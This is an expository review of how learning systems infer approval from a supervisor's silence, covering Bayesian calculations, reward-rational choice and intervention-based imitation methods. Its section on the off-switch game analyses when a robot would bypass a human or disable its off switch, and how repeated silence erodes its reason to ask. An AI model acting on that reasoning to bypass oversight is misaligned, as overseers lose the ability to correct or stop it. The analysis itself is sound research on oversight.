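# Inferring human approval from the absence of correction or intervention

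## What a supervisor's silence can and cannot tell a learning system

A robot or software agent often works on its own while a human supervisor watches. The supervisor can push it, take over the controls or stop it, and engineers later train the system on the record of what happened. An intervention, such as grabbing a robot arm on its way to the wrong bin, probably means the system was doing something wrong. Inferring approval from the absence of correction means also learning from the times when the supervisor did nothing, by counting the system's behaviour at those times as acceptable. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe this convention as treating a decision to correct a robot as a label for incorrect behaviour, and the lack of an intervention as an endorsement.

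An intervention is any act by which the supervisor stops the system or takes control of it. If the act also shows what the system should have done, as when a driver steers a self-driving car back into its lane, it is a correction. Silence is a stretch of behaviour during which the supervisor gives no correction, intervention or other feedback. In the survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a takeover prevents harm, a corrective action supplies something to learn from, and an approval authorises a change. Silence differs from explicit approval, such as clicking "approve", because its meaning has to be inferred from assumptions about when the supervisor would have acted.

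Training on such a record can change the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the robot runs its current policy by default, the human decides when to step in, and retraining brings the policy closer to what the human did. Training can also change the system's estimate of the reward, a number that scores how well an action or outcome serves the person's aims. Systems usually use physical corrections to update this estimate.

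Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) argues that when a person deliberately pushes a robot's arm, the robot's objective is probably wrong and the robot should revise it, for instance by giving more weight to keeping a cup upright. A conventional controller instead returns the arm to its planned path after the push, so an arm that was spilling a drink keeps spilling it. Ten people tried both kinds of robot on household tasks, and they got the right behaviour faster and with less effort from the one that revised its objective. By the same reasoning, if people push when the objective is wrong, the absence of a push is some evidence that the objective is right. The strength of that evidence depends on how reliably they push.

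### Why designers want to use silence

Most of the record a learning system gets from a supervisor is silence. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) trained a one-tenth-scale car to take a sharp corner without collisions while a human expert took over when necessary. The expert was in control for 311 of the 1,120 samples this required, so 72% of the record contained no instruction. In the robot study in *MILE* (2025), people intervened around 30 to 40% of the time. Silence makes up less of the record when the system performs badly. Wang and colleagues programmed their robot arms to head for failure in half of all trials on average, and their participants made over 1,950 corrections in 3,840 trials.

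People interrupt software agents less often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users interrupt the coding agent Claude Code in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. In some of the remaining turns the user is not strictly silent, because the default settings require them to approve each action by hand.

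Silence also costs the supervisor nothing extra. Asking an expert to label every situation a robot meets is tiring, whereas a person who is watching anyway produces silence without effort. The same motive led Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, to train on the facial reactions of people watching an agent. (The watching itself is not free, and the need for it limits how many robots a company can run.)

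Ignoring silence can do harm, too. Spencer and colleagues compared their car, which learned from both silence and takeovers, with a version that learned from takeovers alone. The takeover-only version avoided collisions after fewer samples, but it weaved because its training data consisted largely of abrupt recoveries. Its steering scored 0.0217 on a measure of jerkiness, against 0.0135 for the version that also learned from silence. The comparison used one small car and an expert who had practised intervening consistently.

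### The inference with a fully attentive supervisor

Suppose a robot arm packs boxes in a warehouse, and 20% of its placements are unacceptable, such as a jar under something heavy or an item sticking out above the rim. This 20% is the base rate, the proportion of unacceptable actions before taking the supervisor's response into account. A supervisor who is watching stops 90% of the unacceptable placements (the detection probability, d) and 2% of the acceptable ones (the false-alarm probability, f). If the supervisor is certainly watching and doesn't stop a placement, how likely is it that the placement was unacceptable?

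The answer needs the likelihood of silence under each hypothesis, meaning the probability of silence if that hypothesis is true. If the placement was unacceptable, the likelihood is 1 − d, or 0.10. If it was acceptable, the likelihood is 1 − f, or 0.98. Bayes' rule combines these numbers with the base rate. Its central insight, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem*, is that data confirm a hypothesis whose truth makes them probable. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival:

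posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds that the placement was unacceptable are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, or one bad placement for every four good ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.98, or about 0.102. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of about 0.0255. Dividing these odds by one plus themselves converts them to a probability, 0.0255 / 1.0255, so the supervisor's silence after one placement lowers the probability of an error from 20% to about 2.5%.

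Counting 1,000 placements gives the same result.

| | Supervisor intervenes | Supervisor is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Acceptable | 16 | 784 | 800 |
| Total | 196 | 804 | 1,000 |

Of the 804 silent placements, 20 (2.5%) are unacceptable. The other column shows that an intervention is stronger evidence than silence: it multiplies the odds of an error by d / f, or 45, raising the probability from 20% to 92%, while silence divides the odds by about ten. But there are four silences for every intervention, so a designer who ignores silences discards a lot of evidence, even though each silence is weaker evidence than an intervention.

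The strength of silence as evidence depends almost entirely on the detection probability, d. Doubling the false-alarm probability to 4% leaves the chance of an error after silence at 2.5%, while halving d to 45% raises it to 12%. The chance of an error also depends on the base rate. If an arm got 75% of its placements wrong, the same supervisor's silence would still leave a 23% chance of an error.

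A d of 90% is realistic under good conditions. Wang and colleagues had 60 people each supervise 64 pick-and-place trials. The supervisors had no other task and were promised more pay for more successes. Those who supervised the less competent robot failed to correct 11% of its failures and needlessly corrected 2% of its successes, almost exactly the figures in the packing example. Those who supervised the more competent robot failed to correct 3% of its failures and needlessly corrected 10% of its successes.

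Even this well-placed supervisor's silence indicates at most that the system's behaviour was acceptable. Spencer and colleagues assume that the expert leaves the car alone while its driving is good enough, even if the expert might have steered differently. Similarly, the 784 acceptable silent placements include both neat and barely tolerable ones, and silence does not distinguish between them. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) criticises methods that train a system only to avoid interventions because they rely on the strong assumption that interventions carry enough information to identify the desired behaviour.

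### Other explanations of silence

A supervisor will probably stay silent after an acceptable placement, but may also stay silent after an error. They may have been busy or not looking, seen the error without understanding it, reacted too late, or decided that stopping the arm wasn't worth the effort. These cases leave the same entry in the record as an acceptable placement, so they can produce false approval, which means concluding from silence that behaviour was acceptable when the supervisor would have objected on seeing and understanding it.

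A supervisor who is looking elsewhere won't intervene, whatever the arm does. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, one of whom scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. Another would give the agent a prompt, do something else and come back to inspect the result. The 2.5% figure assumes that the supervisor was certainly watching, so it is too low if there is any chance that nobody was. The system can't reliably estimate that chance from a setting that lets it run unattended. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code approve every action automatically in roughly 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, yet the experienced users also interrupt more often.

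A busy supervisor may have the work in full view without checking any of it. One of the interviewees put speed ahead of quality when rushing, and another said that in a really busy period the lapse might go unnoticed. A designer therefore cannot distinguish attentive from inattentive silence just by asking supervisors afterwards whether they were paying attention.

People can pay attention to work without understanding it, as the same researchers showed in an experiment with 36 people who used a coding agent to write short Python functions. In some tasks the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not catch, such as a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants left the error unresolved in 43 of 71 such tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did some checking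 beyond the compulsory automatic test. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that exposed the error, but in five of those they did not recognise what the evidence meant. Handing in work after examining it is a firmer sign of approval than silence, yet even that did not reliably mean the work was correct.

The success rate of 28 in 71 depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted, since it ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Still, if the packing supervisor caught bad placements at a rate of 28 in 71, silence after a placement would lower the probability of an error only from 20% to about 13%.

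A supervisor's lack of understanding also makes repeated silence less informative. Suppose the arm packs the same item in the same way twice and the supervisor lets it pass both times. If the two silences were independent, each would multiply the odds of an error by 0.102, and the probability of an error would fall to about 0.3%. But a supervisor who does not know that the item is fragile stays silent the second time for the same reason as the first, so the second silence and any later ones add no evidence that the packing is correct.

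Supervisors are sometimes silent only because they are slow to intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novice operators waited for clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping, and one later admitted that they could have intervened sooner. The eight people who supervised a simulated robot in *Q-OIL* (2026) also tended to intervene as it stalled. Wang and colleagues measured how much of the planned path remained when the first correction came. When the arm moved in a way that was direct or easy to read, 14 to 16% of the path remained for the competent robot and under 5% for the incompetent one. They suggest that people gave the incompetent robot the benefit of the doubt until it was clearly about to fail. A method that treats each moment without a correction as approval will therefore count long stretches of movement towards the wrong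 hole as approved, so some labelling methods mark the last moments before a takeover as bad. This fix doesn't work when the supervisor reaches for the stop button after the box has closed, because the record then contains no takeover.

Supervisors also let errors pass on purpose. One of the programmers said the tasks had felt low-stakes and not worth much checking. An experienced robot operator who did intervene thought afterwards that the robot might have corrected itself if given more time. An operator who acts on that thought will watch the error in silence. Intervening also takes effort. In *Q-OIL*, interventions took more effort than full demonstrations for every participant, relative to the length of the best possible trajectory. Supervisors who stay silent for these reasons have seen and understood the error, but their decision depends on the effort of stopping the arm as much as on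 the quality of the placement. If a crooked item takes a minute to straighten and will probably survive the journey anyway, the supervisor lets it go, and a method that doesn't account for that minute will count the placement as good packing.

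## Treating non-intervention as a choice: the reward-rational model

The packing example took the supervisor's detection and false-alarm probabilities as given. A designer can instead derive them from what the supervisor wants. If a supervisor could have stopped the arm but let it run, they probably preferred letting it run, given the effort of stopping it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, built a general model of human feedback on this idea. Under reward-rational choice, a robot interprets what a person does, or doesn't do, as a noisy choice of the option that best meets the person's own objective.

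### Options, outcomes and probabilities

The model starts from a choice set, the options the person had. Sometimes the set is explicit, as when a researcher shows someone two recordings of a robot and asks which is better. A supervisor's choice set is implicit, since nobody presents "stop it" and "let it run" as the options. Jeon and colleagues point out that implicit sets are risky because the designer has to guess them and may guess wrong.

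Each option then needs a reward, and a button press has none of its own. Rewards belong to trajectories, the sequences of states a robot passes through. A grounding function therefore maps every option to the trajectory it leads to. With that in place, the probability that the person picks option c is

P(c) = exp(β × reward of c) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The rationality parameter, β (beta), sets how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is very large they almost always choose the best. In between, they often pick wrongly between options of similar value but rarely pick a much worse one.

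Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form with Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best. Suppose the designer knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best available reward on average. Among all the probability distributions with that average, the exponential one has the highest entropy, so it requires the fewest further assumptions. A larger average shortfall gives a lower β. This is a good reason to use the formula when the designer knows nothing else about the supervisor, but it is not evidence that supervisors behave this way.

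### Silence at the off switch

For a robot with an off switch, the choice set has two members, "off" and "do nothing". "Off" grounds to whatever the robot did until the person pressed the button, followed by standing still for the rest of the allotted time. "Do nothing" grounds to the trajectory the robot was going to execute anyway. Jeon and colleagues write out the probability of "off", and silence takes up the remainder:

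P(silence) = exp(β × r(continue)) / [exp(β × r(continue)) + exp(β × r(stop))]

Suppose the packing arm is about to set a jar on top of a carton. The designer thinks the supervisor is equally likely to care mainly about filling boxes quickly or mainly about protecting the contents. Continuing is worth +2 under the quick objective and −1 under the careful one. Stopping is worth 0, and β is 1.

| | Quick objective | Careful objective |
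|---|---|---|
| Reward for continuing | +2 | −1 |
| exp(reward for continuing) | 7.39 | 0.37 |
| Probability of silence | 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88 | 0.37 / 1.37 = 0.27 |
| Probability of a stop | 0.12 | 0.73 |

If the supervisor stays silent, the probability of the quick objective rises from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%. If they stop the arm, it falls to 14%. The bottom row gives this supervisor's detection probability, 0.73, and false-alarm probability, 0.12. The packing example had to assume values for both. Its values, 90% and 2%, imply a supervisor who behaves as if a bad placement were worth −2.2 and a good one +3.9.

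The 77% depends heavily on β. It would be 66% if β were 0.5 and 95% if β were 3. The designer can't infer β from a record of stops and silences alone, because the formula contains only the product of β and the difference in reward. A careless supervisor with strong preferences produces the same record as a careful one with mild preferences. The designer has to estimate β from other evidence, such as trials in which the supervisor's objective is already known.

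Silence also does little to distinguish between objectives that both favour continuing. If continuing scored +2 under one objective and +5 under the other, the probabilities of silence would be 0.88 and 0.99, and observing silence would raise the probability of the second objective only from 50% to 53%.

To combine several observations, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities, assuming that each choice is independent of the others given the objective. Each silence then multiplies the odds of the quick objective by about 3.3, and three silences raise its probability to 97%. But the designer has to decide what counts as one choice. The person may press the button at any point, so a designer whose log has ten entries per placement could count ten decisions to let the arm continue. If the stakes are the same each time, the designer would then be more than 99.99% sure of the quick objective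 after a single placement, even though the supervisor probably made at most one decision during it.

*MAVRL* (2026), a method for learning rewards from several kinds of feedback, handles stops differently, by modelling when they occur. It gives the stopping time a geometric distribution, so the probability of stopping at a given step is the product of the chances of not stopping at each earlier step and the chance of stopping at this one. The steps before a stop therefore count as evidence, as well as the stop itself.

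*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two-option likelihood unchanged for emergency stops and compares them with demonstrations, corrections and comparisons between trajectories. Given five pieces of feedback of one type, emergency stops left the widest range of possible reward functions, and they also came last with unlimited feedback. Each stop contributes only one inequality, that stopping then was at least as good as continuing along the trajectory. Silence contributes the reverse inequality, so there is little reason to expect it to be more informative.

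*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) also follows the reward-rational formalism for comparisons and corrections, though none of its six feedback types is a stop or a silence. Its baseline experiments set β to infinity, which treats the person as never mistaken. This simplification is convenient for simulated feedback but would be dangerous when interpreting silence. In the jar example, a single silence would reduce the probability of the careful objective to zero, even if the supervisor had only glanced away.

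### Learning from a push, and from no push

A person who can push the arm has many more options than a person with a button. In Jeon and colleagues' account, the choice set for a physical correction contains every change in the arm's position that the person could have made, including a change of zero, which maps to the trajectory the robot had already planned. Not pushing is therefore a choice with its own probability, which is high if the plan was about as good as anything a push could achieve and low if a push would have improved it a lot.

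Suppose a robot is carrying a mug high above a table, and a person can either push the mug down or leave it alone. The person is equally likely to care about the height or not. Lowering the mug is worth 3 to a person who cares and 0 to one who doesn't, and the effort of pushing subtracts 1. With β at 1, a person who doesn't care leaves the mug alone with probability 0.73, and one who does with probability 0.12. Seeing the person leave it alone therefore raises the probability that they don't care from 50% to 86%. If the effort subtracted 3 instead, the probability would rise only to 66%, because even someone who cared would leave the mug alone half the time. The model can thus account for a supervisor who lets a crooked item go to save a minute, provided the designer knows how much the supervisor values that minute.

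The best-known method for learning from pushes does not use this. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) introduced it in the paper behind the household experiment that Robohub described, and *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) derives it more fully. In this method, the person's reward is a weighted sum of task features, such as the cup's angle and its distance from the table, minus a penalty that grows with the square of the force they apply. The robot has to estimate the weights, which the person knows.

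When someone pushes, the robot first works out what trajectory they probably wanted, by spreading the push smoothly along the rest of its plan. It then compares the features of the two trajectories and updates its estimate:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of intended trajectory − features of planned trajectory)

Here α is a learning rate. If closeness to the table adds up to 4 along the planned trajectory and 6 along the intended one, and α is 0.1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.2. The robot replans with the new weights and continues the task. If nobody pushes, the intended trajectory is the same as the planned one, so the difference is zero, the weights don't change, and the published method learns nothing from the absence of a correction.

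The reason lies in an approximation. The original model divides by a sum over every trajectory the person might have wanted, and a robot can't compute that sum in the middle of a task. Losey and colleagues replace it with an estimate centred on the current plan, which gives

P(push) ≈ exp(reward of intended trajectory − reward of planned trajectory − effort)

With no push, both rewards are the same and the effort is zero, so the expression equals 1 whatever the person's objective is. In effect, the approximation treats the current plan as the best available under every objective, even though the absence of a push could have helped test whether it is. The effort penalty also drops out of the update, since a push of a given size takes the same effort under every objective.

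Losey and colleagues compared this method in simulation with a slower one that keeps a probability for each possible objective. When the simulated person followed the noisy-choice model, the fast method's normalised regret, a measure of lost reward, was 0.62, against 0.55 for the slower one. This small gap reflects several approximations, not just the information lost by ignoring silence. In their main simulations, the person pushed whenever the robot strayed beyond a fixed distance from the desired path, so silence guaranteed that the robot was within that distance. The fast method still ignored it.

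Ignoring silence does have the advantage that the robot learns nothing from an empty room. When nobody pushes it, the robot keeps following its current plan, as it would if it had counted the silence as approval, but it doesn't become any surer of its objective.

Pushes are also imperfect evidence. Someone who pulls a cup towards the table may tilt it by accident, and the robot will then learn that tilting is good. Losey and colleagues tried updating only the feature that a push changed most. In a study with 12 people, this worked better when two features needed correcting. When only one did, the robot was less likely to learn a wrong angle for the cup but estimated less accurately how close the cup should be to the table. Their derivation also treats each push as independent of the others, an assumption that *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) drops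 by interpreting a series of pushes together.

### Why permission to continue is evidence

The two-option model of the off switch comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which studies when a robot that can disable its off switch would have a reason not to. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either presses the switch, which is worth 0, or lets the action go ahead, which is worth U. The robot tries to get the human as much value as possible, but it is uncertain what U is.

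A perfectly rational human allows the action if U is zero or more and presses the switch if U is negative. The robot can therefore infer the sign of U from permission, but not its size. Because the human stops bad actions and allows good ones, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

The jar example shows what waiting is worth. With even odds on +2 and −1, acting at once is worth 0.5 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a perfectly rational human is worth 1, because the human blocks the −1 and allows the +2. Waiting for the noisy supervisor with β at 1 is worth about 0.75, still better than acting at once. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define β the other way round, with zero for a rational human, but the two definitions agree at 1.)

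All of this assumes that the human's decision is connected to U. If the supervisor never pressed the switch, waiting would be worth 0.5, the same as acting at once, so the robot would gain nothing by asking. If the supervisor tossed a coin, waiting would be worth only 0.25, and the robot would do better to bypass them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random switch-off to a lightning strike, which carries no information about whether the action was good. Their example of an unreliable human is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have an off switch.

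Whether the robot should wait also depends on its own confidence. With the noisy supervisor, waiting beats acting only while the probability of the quick objective is below about 75%. Above that, the supervisor's mistaken stops do more harm than the correct ones prevent. But one silence is enough to raise the probability from 50% to 77%. If the same decision came up again, the robot would do slightly better by not asking (1.30 against 1.29), and each further silence would widen the gap. If nobody had been watching the first time, the robot would have lost its reason to ask by mistaking a lack of supervision for approval.

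That calculation goes beyond the original game, which has a single round. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) restates the basic result that a robot facing a fully rational human never disables the switch, while a robot facing a less than rational human leaves it alone only if the robot is uncertain. It lists a version with repeated rounds as future work.

### What the model assumes about the supervisor

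The two-option likelihood is correct only if the supervisor had both options. If the stop button is out of reach, the choice set contains only "do nothing", so silence has probability 1 under both objectives and the odds should stay even. A robot that assumes the button was within reach will still move to 77%. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) describes the same mistake with demonstrations, where a robot draws the wrong conclusion because it overestimates what the person could show it. In the most extreme case in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), the robot is so wrong about the options that the person's choice looks like the worst one available for their true objective, so the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of what they want.

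The supervisor also has to know where each option leads. The grounding function uses the trajectory the robot will actually execute, but a person can judge only the one they expect. Suppose a supervisor with the careful objective thinks the jar is empty, and so assigns a value of +2 to placing it on top of the carton. They will then stay silent with probability 0.88, the same as someone with the quick objective, so their silence is no evidence of which objective they have. Similarly, in the off-switch game, permission from a supervisor who knows less than the robot no longer reveals whether U is positive.

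Finally, the inference only works if the supervisor is choosing whether to intervene. Jeon and colleagues tested a version of this assumption with a simulated person who could either correct a robot on a grid or switch it off before it entered lava. When the person corrected the robot instead of switching it off, that choice suggested that reaching the goal mattered. A robot that took account of the unused option learned more than one that didn't, as long as the person had weighed the two options against each other. When the person picked between them at random, the robot that assumed a deliberate choice ended up with badly wrong beliefs and high regret. Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer to drop this assumption for people who are poor at choosing between types of feedback.

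To describe an inattentive supervisor, the likelihood needs a separate probability that they were watching, because lowering β doesn't produce the same behaviour. If stopping is worth 0 and an action is worth less than 0, the model makes a stop at least 50% likely for every non-negative β. It cannot describe the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, who left most of the planted errors in place, unless fixing the code had some downside for them or they valued the faulty code more than the repair. Lowering β also makes the modelled supervisor stop more of the good placements, up to half of them when β is zero, whereas someone looking at their phone doesn't stop any.

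## Turning an uninterrupted record into training labels

Many systems that learn from interventions log the situation, the action and who was in control at each step, then use a fixed rule to turn each step into a training label. They never calculate how likely the supervisor was to stay silent. The rule determines how the system treats silence and errors the supervisor missed.

Suppose the packing arm takes 50 steps towards a bad placement before the supervisor takes over and uses 20 steps to set the jar down properly. Nearly all the rules treat the supervisor's 20 steps as an example to follow, but the rules differ on how to label the arm's 50 steps.

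### Keeping only the takeovers

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to reproduce a person's recorded actions. A policy trained this way on complete demonstrations often fails once a small mistake takes it into a situation no demonstration covered. An older remedy, DAgger, lets the robot act and asks an expert to label the right action in every situation it reaches. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) that a 30-second task at 20 actions a second would need 600 labels.

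In *HG-DAgger* ("human-gated" DAgger; Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the supervisor decides when to take control and give it back. The method stores actions only while the supervisor is in control, so it keeps the last 20 of the packing arm's 70 steps and discards the first 50. An unnoticed error therefore adds nothing to the training data, and the arm learns neither to make the error nor to stop making it. Kelly and colleagues note in a footnote that the method is unsuitable where the human can't quickly identify and react to unsafe situations.

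Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated obstacles. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the behavioural cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times. They acknowledge that the tests were too short for these differences to mean much statistically.

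HG-DAgger also uses the timing of takeovers to set a threshold for the policy's "doubt". The policy is a group of neural networks, and the more their outputs differ, the higher the doubt. The method logs the doubt at the start of each takeover and averages the last quarter of the log to get the threshold. In simulation, the trained car collided 12 times as often per metre when it started in situations above the threshold as when it started below it. A supervisor who reacts late will probably push the threshold too high, since the log will then record the doubt when the car was already in trouble.

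Discarding the robot's own steps loses useful information even when the supervisor misses nothing. Suppose a robot arm can grip a jar by the lid or by the body, and gripping the lid always leads to a takeover in which the supervisor shows how to rescue the jar. HG-DAgger stores only the rescue. If the arm always grips the lid and then copies the rescue perfectly, it matches every stored action, so training does not steer it toward gripping the body instead. Spencer and colleagues constructed a counterexample of this kind to show that a policy can imitate recoveries perfectly and still need one every time.

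### Labelling silence as good enough

Their own method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), uses all 70 steps. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues introduced it in *Learning from Interventions* in 2020 and extended it in the 2021 paper. EIL assumes that there is a good-enough region of situations and actions where the supervisor sees no need to intervene, and that the supervisor takes over as soon as the robot leaves it. In the packing example, this means assuming that the detection probability d is 1 and the false-alarm probability f is 0, so silence would prove that the robot's behaviour was acceptable.

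But the trouble usually starts before the takeover, so EIL labels the last steps before it as bad. With a window of 15 steps, it labels the arm's steps 1 to 35 good enough and steps 36 to 50 bad, and treats steps 51 to 70 as a demonstration.

The labels then become constraints on a learned value function, Q(s, a), which gives the cost of taking action a in situation s. The robot always picks the lowest-cost action, and a threshold, B, separates acceptable costs from unacceptable ones.

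| Label | Constraint | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough | Q(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
| Bad | Q(s, a) > B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
| Demonstration | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ | sum over a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) |

The number of broken constraints is hard to minimise because it changes in jumps, so EIL uses hinge losses instead. A hinge loss is zero when its constraint holds and grows steadily with the size of the violation. EIL minimises the sum of the first two losses and λ times the third, where λ sets the weight given to the demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues set B to 0 and λ to 1.

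If a step without intervention has a cost of 0.4, its loss is 0.4, and training lowers the cost. If the cost is already −0.3, the loss is zero and training doesn't change it. EIL therefore treats the lack of intervention as a sign that the action was acceptable, but not necessarily the best one available. Behavioural cloning would train the policy to repeat the action exactly.

An unnoticed error gets the good-enough label, so training pushes its cost down to B or below. Even an occasional miss matters, because the hinge losses have no margin. If the arm repeats the same bad placement ten times and the supervisor catches nine, nine labels require a cost of at least B and one requires a cost of at most B. The loss is then zero only at exactly B. A good placement that draws an occasional false alarm also ends up at exactly B, so only the demonstrations can separate the two. If the losses required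 costs to differ from B by some margin, the majority of the labels would determine which side of B the cost falls on. A margin would not help with an error that the supervisor never notices, since all its labels would be wrong.

After N rounds of training, EIL is mathematically guaranteed to have produced at least one policy with an expected loss of no more than ε + γ. Here ε is the average loss of the best single choice of parameters in hindsight, and γ is the average regret, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. A version of the guarantee holds even if the supervisor gives no demonstrations and can only press an emergency stop. But the loss measures agreement with the labels, so a policy can indefinitely repeat an error the supervisor never notices and still satisfy the guarantee.

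### How long the bad window should be

The figure of 15 steps comes from the car's planner. At each step, the car chooses among 64 short paths, each 15 steps or about three metres long, carries out the first movement and then plans again. When it ends up somewhere bad, it has typically been planning to go there for about 15 steps, so Spencer and colleagues label all of those steps as bad. They also considered the supervisor's reaction time, but it was usually much shorter than the planner's 15-step horizon.

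Another designer could choose a different window length. If the window is too short, the start of the trouble is still labelled good enough, and if it is too long, some good driving is labelled bad. According to Spencer and colleagues, a poor choice makes performance decline gradually to about the level of HG-DAgger. They also allow the first part of the takeover to be labelled bad, because the supervisor starts from a bad position, but they found this unnecessary with a skilled driver.

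### What the robot car learned

The one-tenth-scale car experiment compared EIL with behavioural cloning and HG-DAgger on a sharp right turn. All three methods started with the same very bad settings and one complete example. The table's sample counts are how much data each method needed before it consistently avoided collisions. The other columns describe the policies after 24 rounds of 70 steps.

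| | Supervisor's samples | All samples | Jerkiness | Mean distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

HG-DAgger, the takeover-only version from the earlier comparison, avoided collisions sooner but weaved. It also kept slightly farther from the obstacles than EIL. Behavioural cloning steered most smoothly but never learned to avoid collisions, so low jerkiness alone is a poor measure of driving quality.

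In the reviews that the conference Robotics: Science and Systems published of the 2020 paper by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, one reviewer thought the comparison might be unfair because HG-DAgger had used half as many samples. That objection is weaker for jerkiness, because Spencer and colleagues measured it after the same number of rounds for every method. Another reviewer suggested that people driving for HG-DAgger might not have been trying to demonstrate smoothness, in which case EIL was learning a second goal that HG-DAgger had little chance to learn.

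In simulation, EIL did better than HG-DAgger on both sample counts. HG-DAgger is EIL without the two losses for good-enough and bad steps, so the gap measures fairly directly how much the timing of interventions and silences adds. But the simulated supervisor was a program that took over whenever the cost of the car's action exceeded a fixed threshold, so its silence always meant that the action was good enough, as EIL assumes.

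Spencer and colleagues then varied that threshold and measured the results after 200 steps. A supervisor with a very low threshold took over constantly, which used up expert samples and kept the car from making mistakes it could have learned from. A supervisor with a very high threshold almost never intervened, and the car failed to learn because it received no corrections or demonstrations. Nearly all of its steps would have been labelled good enough, and the log would have looked much the same if the supervisor had left the room instead of tolerating the car's mistakes.

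A third experiment used a racing game with an inconsistent supervisor, a neural network that often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike. As a result, some bad situations were labeled good, and vice versa. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. HG-DAgger stalled even though it ignores silence, perhaps because the same unreliable network also triggered the takeovers and supplied the demonstrations.

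### Copying what the supervisor allowed

EIL's constraints compare actions from a list of possible ones, which is awkward for a robot arm that can move in any direction by any amount. Mandlekar and colleagues' Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) works with continuous movements. It trains a policy to imitate both the supervisor's actions and the robot's own, drawing half of each training batch from each group. Imitating the robot's actions keeps the new policy close to the old one, and the equal split stops those actions from outweighing the supervisor's much rarer takeovers.

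They tested it on simulated robot arms, which people supervised through a web browser and controlled by moving a smartphone. One operator taught an arm to thread a rod through a ring, and three operators taught it to load a coffee machine.

| Success rate after three rounds | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
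| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| IWR without the equal split | 74.7% | – |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Adding the silent steps without reweighting them did not beat HG-DAgger on the threading task, partly because of the data each method had collected. When Mandlekar and colleagues trained both methods on the same data, the unweighted version was about 3 to 5 percentage points better. In its own three rounds of training, though, the method clearly outperformed HG-DAgger only when it reweighted the silent steps.

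IWR copies everything the robot did, including the steps that led to a takeover. Of the 200 bad placements in the packing example, the supervisor stops 180 and misses 20. IWR trains on all of the 20 missed errors and on the arm's approach to the other 180, so most of the bad behaviour it copies comes from errors the supervisor noticed.

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, removed those approaches from the training data. Their system, Sirius, sorts samples into initial demonstrations, takeovers, ordinary robot actions and robot actions just before a takeover. It decides what share of the training each class should have and gives every sample this weight:

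weight = desired share of its class / actual share of its class

Takeovers get half of the total training weight, the actions just before them get none, demonstrations keep their share of the log, and ordinary robot actions get the rest. If a log is 10% demonstrations, 15% takeovers, 5% actions just before takeovers and 70% ordinary robot actions, each takeover sample gets a weight of 50 / 15, or about 3.3, and each ordinary robot action gets 40 / 70, or about 0.57.

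An error loses its weight only if the supervisor notices it. Otherwise it keeps a weight of 0.57, which is less than a takeover gets, but the policy still learns to copy it.

Sirius also discards the 15 actions before each takeover, though for a different reason from EIL. Its operator took about two seconds to react, during which the robot performed roughly 15 actions. A slower operator would need a longer window. When Liu and colleagues treated these actions as ordinary robot actions, the policy got worse.

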